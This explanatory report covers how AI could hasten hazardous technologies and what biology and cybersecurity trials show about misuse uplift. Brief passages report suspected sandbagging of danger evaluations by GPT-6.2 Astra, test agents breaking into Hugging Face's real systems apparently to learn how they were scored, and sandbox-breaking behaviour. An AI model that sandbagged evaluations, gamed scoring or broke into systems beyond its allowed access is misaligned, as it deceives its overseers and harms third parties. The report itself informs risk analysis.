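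The main reason to doubt the danger is that a mirror bacterium could not digest many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on. According to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington thought that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and that the alarm was premature. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and that many environments contain enough of them. They also argue that a mirror bacterium able to live in only a few places could still do unprecedented and irreversible harm. Ellington's objection therefore counts against the worst ecological scenario more than against the danger as a whole.

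To make a mirror bacterium, scientists would have to build a fully living cell from non-living parts, which nobody yet knows how to do even with ordinary molecules. They would also need to make a very large set of mirror components, which is slow and expensive. Stanford (2024) interviewed two members of the *Science* group. Mark Davis thought scientists might have the knowledge in 10 or 20 years, and Drew Endy put the cost of an attempt at about $500 million.

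Other estimates are similar. Two more members of the group, writing for Think Global Health, give a range of 10 to 30 years. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says experts expect that mirror life could be created within the next few decades. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* repeated the original estimate of at least a decade. These sources mostly rely on the same small community, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

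The science has advanced since 2024. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled SpudCell from non-living chemicals, according to The Straits Times. It can copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. This brings one of the two hard problems closer to a solution, though SpudCell isn't a mirror cell and, by the usual definition, isn't alive. The Singapore scientists think the time left may be shorter than people first believed.

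AI could shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei argued that an AI more capable than any then available could shorten it considerably. As in other sciences, the saving depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose the project would take 20 years and AI makes the thinking ten times as fast. If half the time is laboratory work that doesn't speed up, the project takes 11 years. If only a tenth is laboratory work, it takes less than four. Nobody has measured this share, and the people who know the field best have little reason to publish a detailed breakdown.

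Somebody would also have to want to create mirror bacteria. They have few benefits that scientists couldn't get in safer ways, and as a weapon they would endanger whoever released them. Kalra and colleagues think people might try anyway if they reject the warnings, believe they can contain the organism or imagine that it would make a controllable weapon. They expect few reliable warning signs, and by the time someone first succeeds, it could be too late for prevention. AI would increase the risk if it lowered the cost, because the current $500 million price excludes almost everyone.

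Mirror molecules, unlike mirror organisms, are already useful. The Straits Times cites etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. The body's enzymes break such molecules down slowly, so medicines made from them can last longer. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on a meeting of experts in January 2025, therefore separates research on mirror components from research on anything that can reproduce. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, warned that "we should not restrict research too early". Most scientists on both sides of the debate would allow mirror molecules but forbid creating a mirror organism. They disagree about how close research should be allowed to get to one, and faster research would give them less time to agree.

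### Pathogens more dangerous than natural ones

Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce and spread, whether or not they kill people, but a designer could aim directly for harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of synthetic pathogens that spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment, stay hidden for longer and kill nearly everyone they infect. For comparison, the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population.

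The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, distinguishes two effects of AI on biological risk in *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025). AI could help malicious people reach their goals faster and more effectively. Specialised biological design tools could also "raise the ceiling" by making possible pathogens worse than any found in nature or any that people could design with present knowledge. NTI says this could be feasible within the next few years if developers don't build adequate safeguards, but it calls the timeline uncertain. It says a skilled attacker with such tools could cause an event as damaging as the COVID-19 pandemic or much worse.

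"Within the next few years" is much earlier than any estimate for mirror bacteria. One reason is that pathogens already exist, so nobody would have to build a new kind of life. However, the statement is a warning about what could become feasible, and an organisation that exists to prevent such attacks has good reason to give the early end of the range.

The main intellectual obstacle is predicting how a modified pathogen would behave. A change that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one way may weaken it in another, and laboratory results don't reliably show how a disease would spread through a population. AI has few examples to learn from of the properties that would make a new pandemic worst, and no legitimate experiment could provide them. An AI-designed pathogen might therefore turn out to be harmless even if computer models predicted it would be devastating.

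The physical obstacle is laboratory work, which takes equipment, practice and time. AI can advise people on this work, and researchers have measured how much the advice helps, but in most laboratories AI can't yet do the skilled manual work itself. Automated laboratories could reduce this obstacle for those who control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect rapid progress to make gene synthesis cheaper and to reduce the expertise that bioweapons require. Of the five hazards discussed here, this one most clearly combines all three effects of AI.

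### Atom-by-atom manufacturing

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny machines could build things by moving molecules into exact positions. A factory with enough of these machines could make almost any stable structure, from computer chips to medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this atomically precise manufacturing. They worry that it could also produce other weapons on this list, including mirror bacteria, and new ones such as non-biological viruses.

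The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought machines that build things atom by atom were impossible. He gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and there isn't room for that many "fingers" in such a small space. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would also stick to the atoms they were placing.

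Drexler answered that his designs had no fingers and would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, does. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley responded that biological machinery works in water and can't make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler replied that his machines would position molecules mechanically instead of using water and enzymes.

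Both were partly right. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build complex things to a plan, so any argument that this is impossible must be wrong. But ribosomes make only proteins, so they don't show that a machine could make almost anything, and nobody has yet built Drexler's general-purpose factory. In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the idea at the request of Congress. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to do, and it recommended experiments.

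Scientists can already place single atoms. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 of them, using the tip of a special microscope. The difficulty is speed, because at one atom a second, assembling a gram of carbon would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

Drexler's solution was to have the machines build more machines. He imagined one that contained a billion atoms and placed a million atoms a second, so it could copy itself in under 17 minutes. At one atom a second, copying it would take 32 years.

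Designing such machines is largely a matter of calculation, so AI might help a great deal, for example by simulating millions of parts and discarding those that would fall apart. But engineers would still have to make the first machine with tools that are far too crude, and learn from the failures. They would also need specialised materials that nobody produces today, which could cause the kind of delay that Chan and colleagues warn about. No credible survey includes an estimate of when the technology will arrive. If it ever does, AI could plausibly be what made it possible, because human researchers have made little progress on the general version in 40 years.

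### Very large swarms of small weapons

Small armed drones are already common in war, but huge autonomous swarms are speculative. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, engineers can build winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and a drone with a lethal payload could be as small as a large beetle. They calculate that one such weapon for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, so someone might build them quickly and in secret.

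Storing eight billion insect-sized drones in one hangar would be easier than building them or getting them to their targets. Ukraine, one of the world's largest makers of small attack drones, produced roughly two million in 2024. At that rate, making eight billion would take 4,000 years, or about 12 if production doubled every year. An insect-sized drone also has room for only a tiny battery, so it can't fly far, and somebody would have to carry it close to its target.

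Far fewer than eight billion drones could still do terrible harm. Tens of thousands could overwhelm a city's defences, and several countries already have the factories to make that many. They lack software that can coordinate a swarm and find targets when an enemy blocks its radio signals. Developing this software is ordinary AI research, so better AI would help directly and almost immediately. Large swarms are probably the first of these hazards that a state with a strong drone industry could produce.

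Software would spread more easily than factories. A small group could copy a program that controls 10,000 drones, but it would still have to buy or build the drones without anyone noticing. AI could later help with this if robots made manufacturing much faster and cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion, in which they think output might double every few years or even every few months.

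They also say that drones may favour attackers, because a swarm currently costs much less than protection against one. That could change, because Ukraine now shoots down some attack drones with cheap interceptor drones, which can use the same software advances.

### Sensors and missile defences that weaken deterrence

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if the victim could strike back. Countries protect this ability by hiding missiles in submarines and on moving trucks. A country that could find and destroy those missiles might believe that it could attack safely. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that truly effective missile defence could have this result even if the first strike missed some weapons, since the defence could shoot those down after launch. A country that expected its rival to build such a defence might also feel pressure to attack before the defence was ready.

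The abilities to find missiles and to intercept them are more dangerous together than separately. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads. If a surprise attack destroys 90% of them and defences stop 90% of the rest, ten still get through, and few leaders would accept the loss of ten cities. If both figures rise to 99%, improvements that look modest on their own, the expected number that get through falls to 0.1.

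In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could make them more vulnerable still by finding faint traces of a submarine or missile truck in huge amounts of data. But it can't analyse signals that no sensor has recorded. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so watching a whole ocean would take an immense network of sensors, and the other side could respond with quieter submarines and decoys.

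Missile defence is harder still. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to have a reliable defence within 15 years even against a small North Korean attack. One persistent problem is telling real warheads from decoys in space. AI might get better at this, but the defender would still have to build and maintain many interceptors, and could never test the whole system against a real attack. The attacker can often offset extra interceptors by adding warheads, which may cost less.

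This technology wouldn't spread to small groups, because only a few rich states could afford it. It could cause harm before it worked. A government that wrongly believed its missiles were vulnerable might adopt a policy of launching them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

Faster industry could increase nuclear danger by letting countries build many more bombs. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a full-scale war with today's arsenals probably wouldn't cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that a war with arsenals many times larger might. Some climate scientists think today's arsenals are already large enough to cause one. Several countries have known how to make nuclear weapons for decades, so the obstacles to larger arsenals are materials and political decisions.

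### How the five hazards compare

| Hazard | Main gap in knowledge | Main physical obstacle | Published views on feasibility and date | What AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria, which might escape immune systems and predators | How to assemble a living cell from non-living parts | Making the mirror components, at a cost of perhaps $500 million | At least 10 years from 2024, perhaps 30 | Could bring them forward, then let more people try |
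| Pathogens worse than natural ones | Predicting how a new pathogen would behave in people | Skilled laboratory work | Possibly within a few years, with great uncertainty | Could make new kinds possible, sooner and for more people |
| Atom-by-atom manufacturing, which could produce other weapons | How to design a general machine that can copy itself | Present tools place atoms far too slowly | No agreed date, and the general version may be impossible | Could make it possible at all |
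| Very large drone swarms | Software to coordinate the drones and find targets | Batteries, factories and transport | Small drones exist, and no agreed date for huge swarms | Would bring them forward, mostly for states at first |
| Sensors and missile defences that weaken deterrence | Detecting faint signals and recognising decoys | Sensors and interceptors in great numbers | Reliable missile defence unlikely before 2040 | Could bring them forward for a few powerful states |

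A tenfold increase in the speed of thinking would affect these hazards very differently. Drone software could improve within months, while a defence against hundreds of missiles would still take many years to build. Atom-by-atom manufacturing has the largest gap in knowledge, so AI could in principle change its prospects most, but forecasts about it are also the least trustworthy.

### Is there an invention that civilisation can't survive?

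In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is due to luck rather than caution.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. He calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, no authority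 can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would be willing to cause mass destruction. He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's illustration | A related hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so easy to make that a few destructive people are enough | "Easy nukes" that anyone could make at home | Designed pathogens, if many people could make them |
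| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a weapon | A nuclear first strike that seems safe | Sensors and missile defences |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing a little damage | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Waste heat from enormous growth in fusion power |
| 0 | An invention has a hidden danger that nobody recognises in time | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Mirror bacteria before anyone understood the risk |

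The fusion example comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees, even though each plant on its own would be clean and useful.

Mirror bacteria show how a hazard can change from one that researchers might create unknowingly to one that someone might create to cause harm. For years, some researchers saw making these bacteria as an attractive scientific goal and didn't know about the danger. The 2024 warning removed much of the risk that researchers would make them without knowing the danger. If the method later became cheap, the main worry would be the few people willing to use it to cause harm. Faster research could make such warnings less likely to come in time, because experts need time to notice a danger that nobody is looking for.

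Bostrom claims only that we can't be confident his hypothesis is false, which is one reason to criticize it. Because the hypothesis is that a black ball will come "at some point", another safe century wouldn't refute it. It also provides no way to estimate the chance that any particular technology will be a black ball. It helps sort dangers into kinds, but it isn't evidence that mirror bacteria or atom-by-atom factories can exist.

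The urn analogy is also misleading in one respect, because the colours of the balls are fixed, whereas one technology can make another more or less dangerous. A new pathogen is much less dangerous in a world that can detect it within days and protect people from infection, so the order of inventions matters. Bostrom accepts this and recommends developing protective technologies first.

Another objection is that knowing how to make a weapon is rarely enough. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons failed. Every known weapon of mass destruction requires rare skills or materials, while easy nukes would require neither. The reply is that AI could supply some of the missing skill, so past failures are now a weaker guide to the future.

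The sharpest disagreement is about the remedy. Bostrom says states might need to watch everyone almost all the time to stop every individual from using an easy weapon, and the world might need much stronger global government to stop states from attacking one another. Critics argue that a government with these powers could become a permanent tyranny, itself a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and doesn't recommend total surveillance outright. Such a system would probably do more harm than good if a black ball is unlikely, but refusing all such measures could be fatal if one is likely, and nobody can yet calculate how likely one is.

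## What do biology and cybersecurity show about dual-use risk so far?

Biology and cybersecurity are the two fields where researchers have measured how much AI helps people do dangerous things that are already possible. They can't run experiments on weapons that don't exist. The usual measure is misuse uplift, or how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they already had. In a large biology laboratory trial in 2025, AI gave beginners a modest advantage at most. In cybersecurity, AI can now find serious flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, sometimes without human guidance.

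### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

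Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked with a virus that doesn't cause disease. They received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three steps. Before the trial, both its planners and outside forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate.

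| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

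Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. They estimate that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the same calculation gives an 85.5% chance that AI helps. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

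A 1.4-fold uplift would add little danger by itself. In the earlier example, one in a million of the people able to use a weapon does so each year, so increasing their number from 1,000 to 1,400 raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.14%. At the top of the interval, the chance is still only 0.26%. The trial gives no evidence that the models of mid-2025 could raise the number to a million, as in the more dangerous version of the example.

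Success rates outside the trial could be lower or higher than these figures. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and tested them separately. Somebody working alone would have to find a laboratory and materials and make the steps work together, so real success rates would probably be lower. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and most of the models they used, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, are now well over a year old. GPT-5 was available only for the last dozen sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst that frontier AI could do.

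### Why are the written tests so much more alarming?

AI now does far better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, excluding questions it refused to answer, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. High scores don't guarantee that a beginner using the model will succeed. Nearly all of Hong's participants failed, although the models they used also scored highly for their time.

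One reason is that experts write the test questions. A question in the right technical terms already contains much of what a beginner doesn't know, including which detail of a failed experiment matters. A beginner may also fail to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded a picture to it, and those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

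Another reason is that some hands-on skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But a lack of manual skill can't explain the whole result. Growing cells was expected to be especially hard without a teacher, yet 55.3% of the people with only the internet managed it, as did 68.8% of those with AI. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which required choosing the right fragments and reagents. The AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for that task. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, which could close some of the gap between tests and laboratory work even if people's manual skills don't improve.

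Equipment and materials are a separate barrier. Suppose 100 beginners fail at a procedure, 40 because they don't know what to do and 60 because of poor technique, poor equipment or missing materials. Perfect advice would help at most 40 of them succeed, however well the adviser scored on tests.

An AI that controlled an automated laboratory could run experiments without relying on people to do the manual work. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on this in a simulation of a well-equipped facility. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of genetic work on three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes, with no help once the run began. OpenAI and Sequitur haven't yet settled what score would be worrying. A simulation also leaves out failures of real equipment and living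 cells that its designers didn't anticipate.

### What do the developers' danger ratings mean?

Anthropic and OpenAI rate each new model for biological danger, and both distinguish between help with existing kinds of weapon and help with new ones. Anthropic uses CB-1 for abilities that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for abilities that could help make novel ones. OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical. The table's definition of Critical comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

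| Level | What the model must be able to do | A recent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Help make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having this ability |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Help make novel ones | Claude Opus 5.5 falls short |
| OpenAI High | Give a beginner meaningful help in causing severe biological harm | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reach it |
| OpenAI Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a known or new one without people by controlling laboratory equipment | Not reached |

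Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as only slightly different from Claude Mythos 5.1 in biology. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so its ratings from before and after that change may not be comparable.

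A High rating doesn't mean that anyone has measured a large uplift. In a 2025 system card excerpted by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. This is consistent with the trial's result. A company that waits for proof of danger may get it too late, so it can reasonably restrict a model whose uplift might turn out to be 1.4 or even 1. But a precautionary rating is poor evidence of how large the uplift is.

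The November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also gave conflicting results. SecureBio found some gains and some losses but no distinct jump in biological ability, while Sequitur found large improvements. OpenAI's own High-level tests showed a slight decline, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He suspects that the model recognised it was being tested and did worse than it could have, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI did find more signs that this model recognises tests. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, and a small update could easily produce mixed results without any sandbagging.

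OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology. Thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 is there already, though he isn't confident.

The ratings also describe what a model can do with its safeguards removed, which is more than most users can get it to do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's widely available Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, while approved organisations can apply to use the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

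Some of the people who need watching may be trained scientists rather than beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (the quotation is from CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This is far from proof that they were making a weapon, because the same work often has a medical purpose. But trained scientists already have the hands-on skill that Hong's participants lacked, so we can't tell from the trial how much AI would help them.

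### How far has AI gone in cybersecurity?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it. In April 2026 an AI model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. In May the result was six of ten.

With only ten attempts, a rise at least this large would happen by chance about 18% of the time even if the true success rate hadn't changed. In a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can also double the number of successes. If each of the 32 steps succeeded equally often and independently, completing them all in three attempts out of ten would require 96.3% reliability per step, and six out of ten would require 98.4%.

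In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute estimated that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The newest models were ahead of the trend on the institute's own cyber tasks. The trend and the simulated attack show what AI can do in tests, but not how often it would succeed against a company whose security staff noticed the intrusion and cut it off.

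OpenAI also has a Critical level for cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* lists two ways for a model to reach it. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model had reached this level, and in September it gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol have since received it too.

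According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra got the browser to run an attacker's instructions in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the flaws were already public, the test measures only how well the models turn known flaws into working attacks.

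In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

Outsiders have confirmed some of the other results. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers using a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classified them as high-severity. OpenAI also says the model helped build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that were already public. That percentage would overstate the model's ability if descriptions of the flaws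 were in its training data.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks also broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The incident shows that capable AI can cause harm even when no person intends it, whereas most discussion of dual-use risk assumes that somebody does.

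### The flaws that took websites offline

On 21 October 2026, governments and companies in many countries shut down websites because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. The flaws could let attackers take over a web server without a password. The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif found them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found them separately some weeks later, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

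PHP's developers were secretly preparing a fix when details leaked, a day before its planned release. The American and British security agencies urged website owners to install the fix at once. Many of the sites that went offline did so as a precaution, not because anyone had broken into them. They included dozens of British and Finnish government services, according to KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026).

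The 70% in that headline is Wiz's estimate of the share of websites that use PHP, and far fewer were at risk. ETV Bharat's *Websites Go Dark As AI Exposes Critical Security Flaws* (2026) explains that the flaws exposed only sites that ran PHP on their own servers, and that operators of many large sites could install the fix quickly.

The head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said it saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. Amazon had detected one attempt before the flaws became public, aimed at a decoy server, and couldn't explain how the attacker knew about them. These counts don't show how many attacks succeeded, because attackers' programs can try the same trick on millions of sites, most of which may be safe from it. Ryan Austin of Calif said soon afterwards that successful attacks didn't appear to be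 widespread. There is good evidence of the flaws, the shutdowns and the attempted attacks, but not of a worldwide wave of successful break-ins.

It is unclear how much AI helped in finding the flaws, which had been in PHP for more than a decade. Wiz claims that with AI "a single researcher completed in a week" what would have taken a world-class team months, according to Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw*. But Wiz sells security and belongs to a company that sells AI, and nobody tested the claim against a human team. OpenAI was also paying people to search PHP's code, which would have raised the chance of finding something even without AI. Still, two teams using the same model found the same flaws within weeks of each other, so a criminal group with that model might have found them too.

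OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical because it could find flaws and parts of attacks but couldn't complete attacks by itself. For PHP, human experts supplied the missing parts. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends heavily on what AI can do alone, so a model below it can still help skilled people do something with worldwide consequences.

### Why is the digital danger ahead?

An AI that attacks software gets a result from each attempt within seconds or minutes, and can then try something else. It needs no materials beyond computing power. In a biology laboratory, a mistake may not show up for days.

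Repeated attempts make the contrast larger. An AI that completes a simulated attack three times in ten has an even chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. Hong's participants with AI had a 5.2% chance of completing the core sequence in eight weeks. At that rate, a beginner who learned nothing between attempts would need 13 attempts, or two years, to have an even chance of success. People do learn between attempts, but they also run out of money and supplies. Failed attacks on real networks can also alert defenders.

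The two results also measure different things, because beginners did the work with AI's advice in the biology trial, while AI did the work itself in the network test. A cybersecurity trial with beginners might show a smaller uplift than the AI's own performance suggests, because they too would have to know what to ask for and recognise a wrong answer. But a beginner's lack of skill hardly matters if AI can carry out the whole attack.

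Biological vulnerabilities are also harder to fix than digital ones. Website owners can stop an attack by installing a fix for the flaw it exploits, but there is no equivalent way to protect eight billion people from a pathogen. A much smaller uplift in biology than in cybersecurity could therefore still be more dangerous.

### Does this evidence apply to technologies that don't exist yet?

Hong's trial measured whether beginners could carry out procedures that experts already know. To create a mirror bacterium, leading experts would have to invent new procedures. AI might greatly help an expert choose among a thousand designs even if it does little for a beginner who can't hold a pipette steady. The trial's figure of 1.42 therefore doesn't indicate how soon such a technology could arrive.

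OpenAI's more recent tests come closer. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This offers some reassurance about designed pathogens, but the verdict comes from only two people, and they used simple, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. An expert who gave the model detailed problems could get more from it. Thezvi's worry about sandbagging also applies here.

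Another of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Good predictions would reduce the number of experiments needed in dangerous fields as well as useful ones. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each were a yes-or-no question, random guessing would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time, so only a very high score would be good evidence that a model can predict results.

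The cybersecurity results apply best to speculative technologies that are mostly software, such as programs to coordinate a large drone swarm. But even for these, the evidence is mainly about finding weaknesses in existing programs. Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, even though the model matched or outperformed its predecessors on every cyber test in its system card.

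AI's weakness at inventing biological threats may come from the lack of a quick way to check biological ideas. It can't come from a general inability to find anything new, because AI has produced original proofs in mathematics. If slow checking is the cause, better simulations and automated laboratories could reduce the weakness. A randomised trial in which trained biologists tackled an unsolved but harmless problem, some with AI and some without, would be better evidence about this than another trial with beginners.

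## Could defences and governments keep up?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attack or protection easier and cheaper. Analysts often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the defender has the advantage. AI can lower costs for both sides, so we can't tell who gains just from knowing that it speeds up attackers.

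In cybersecurity, much depends on how fast defenders notice an intruder and how fast the intruder gets past each layer of protection. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) multiplies the rate of detection by the average time it takes to get past a layer, and calls the result the defensive speed advantage. If detection and break-ins both happen at random times, an intruder gets through n layers unnoticed with a probability of

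1 / (1 + s)ⁿ

where s is the defensive speed advantage. With ten layers and an s of 1, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, s stays the same and so do the odds. But if only the attackers become twice as fast, s falls to 0.5 and one attack in 58 succeeds. The defenders would then need 17 layers to get back to the old odds.

Defenders can also slow an attack down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how much data can leave at once. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so extra speed may help them less than it seems. But attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders can. CNAS (2025), an American security research organisation, points out that attackers with a high appetite for risk are better able to accept failures and collateral damage. For example, a criminal loses little if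 an AI agent fails repeatedly, but a hospital can't risk an AI defender disconnecting its patient monitors.

History is weak evidence about weapons that don't exist yet, though some people find it reassuring. Deaths in conflict per person have risen and fallen for centuries with no clear long-run trend, although weapons have improved enormously. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Nuclear weapons, for instance, make it very easy to destroy a city, yet no country has used one in war since 1945.

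### When does more effort help the defender?

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both attackers and defenders invest more. A wall along half a border is almost useless because attackers can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection. Extra investment by both sides can therefore help the attacker while gaps remain and help the defender once they close.

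They apply the idea to "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each side searching independently. The expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Share that defenders miss | Zero-days the attackers hold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
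| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

Better search tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. Nobody knows how many flaws real software has, so we can't say exactly where we are in the table. But most of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's model helped to exploit were previously unknown, which suggests that defenders still have many flaws to find.

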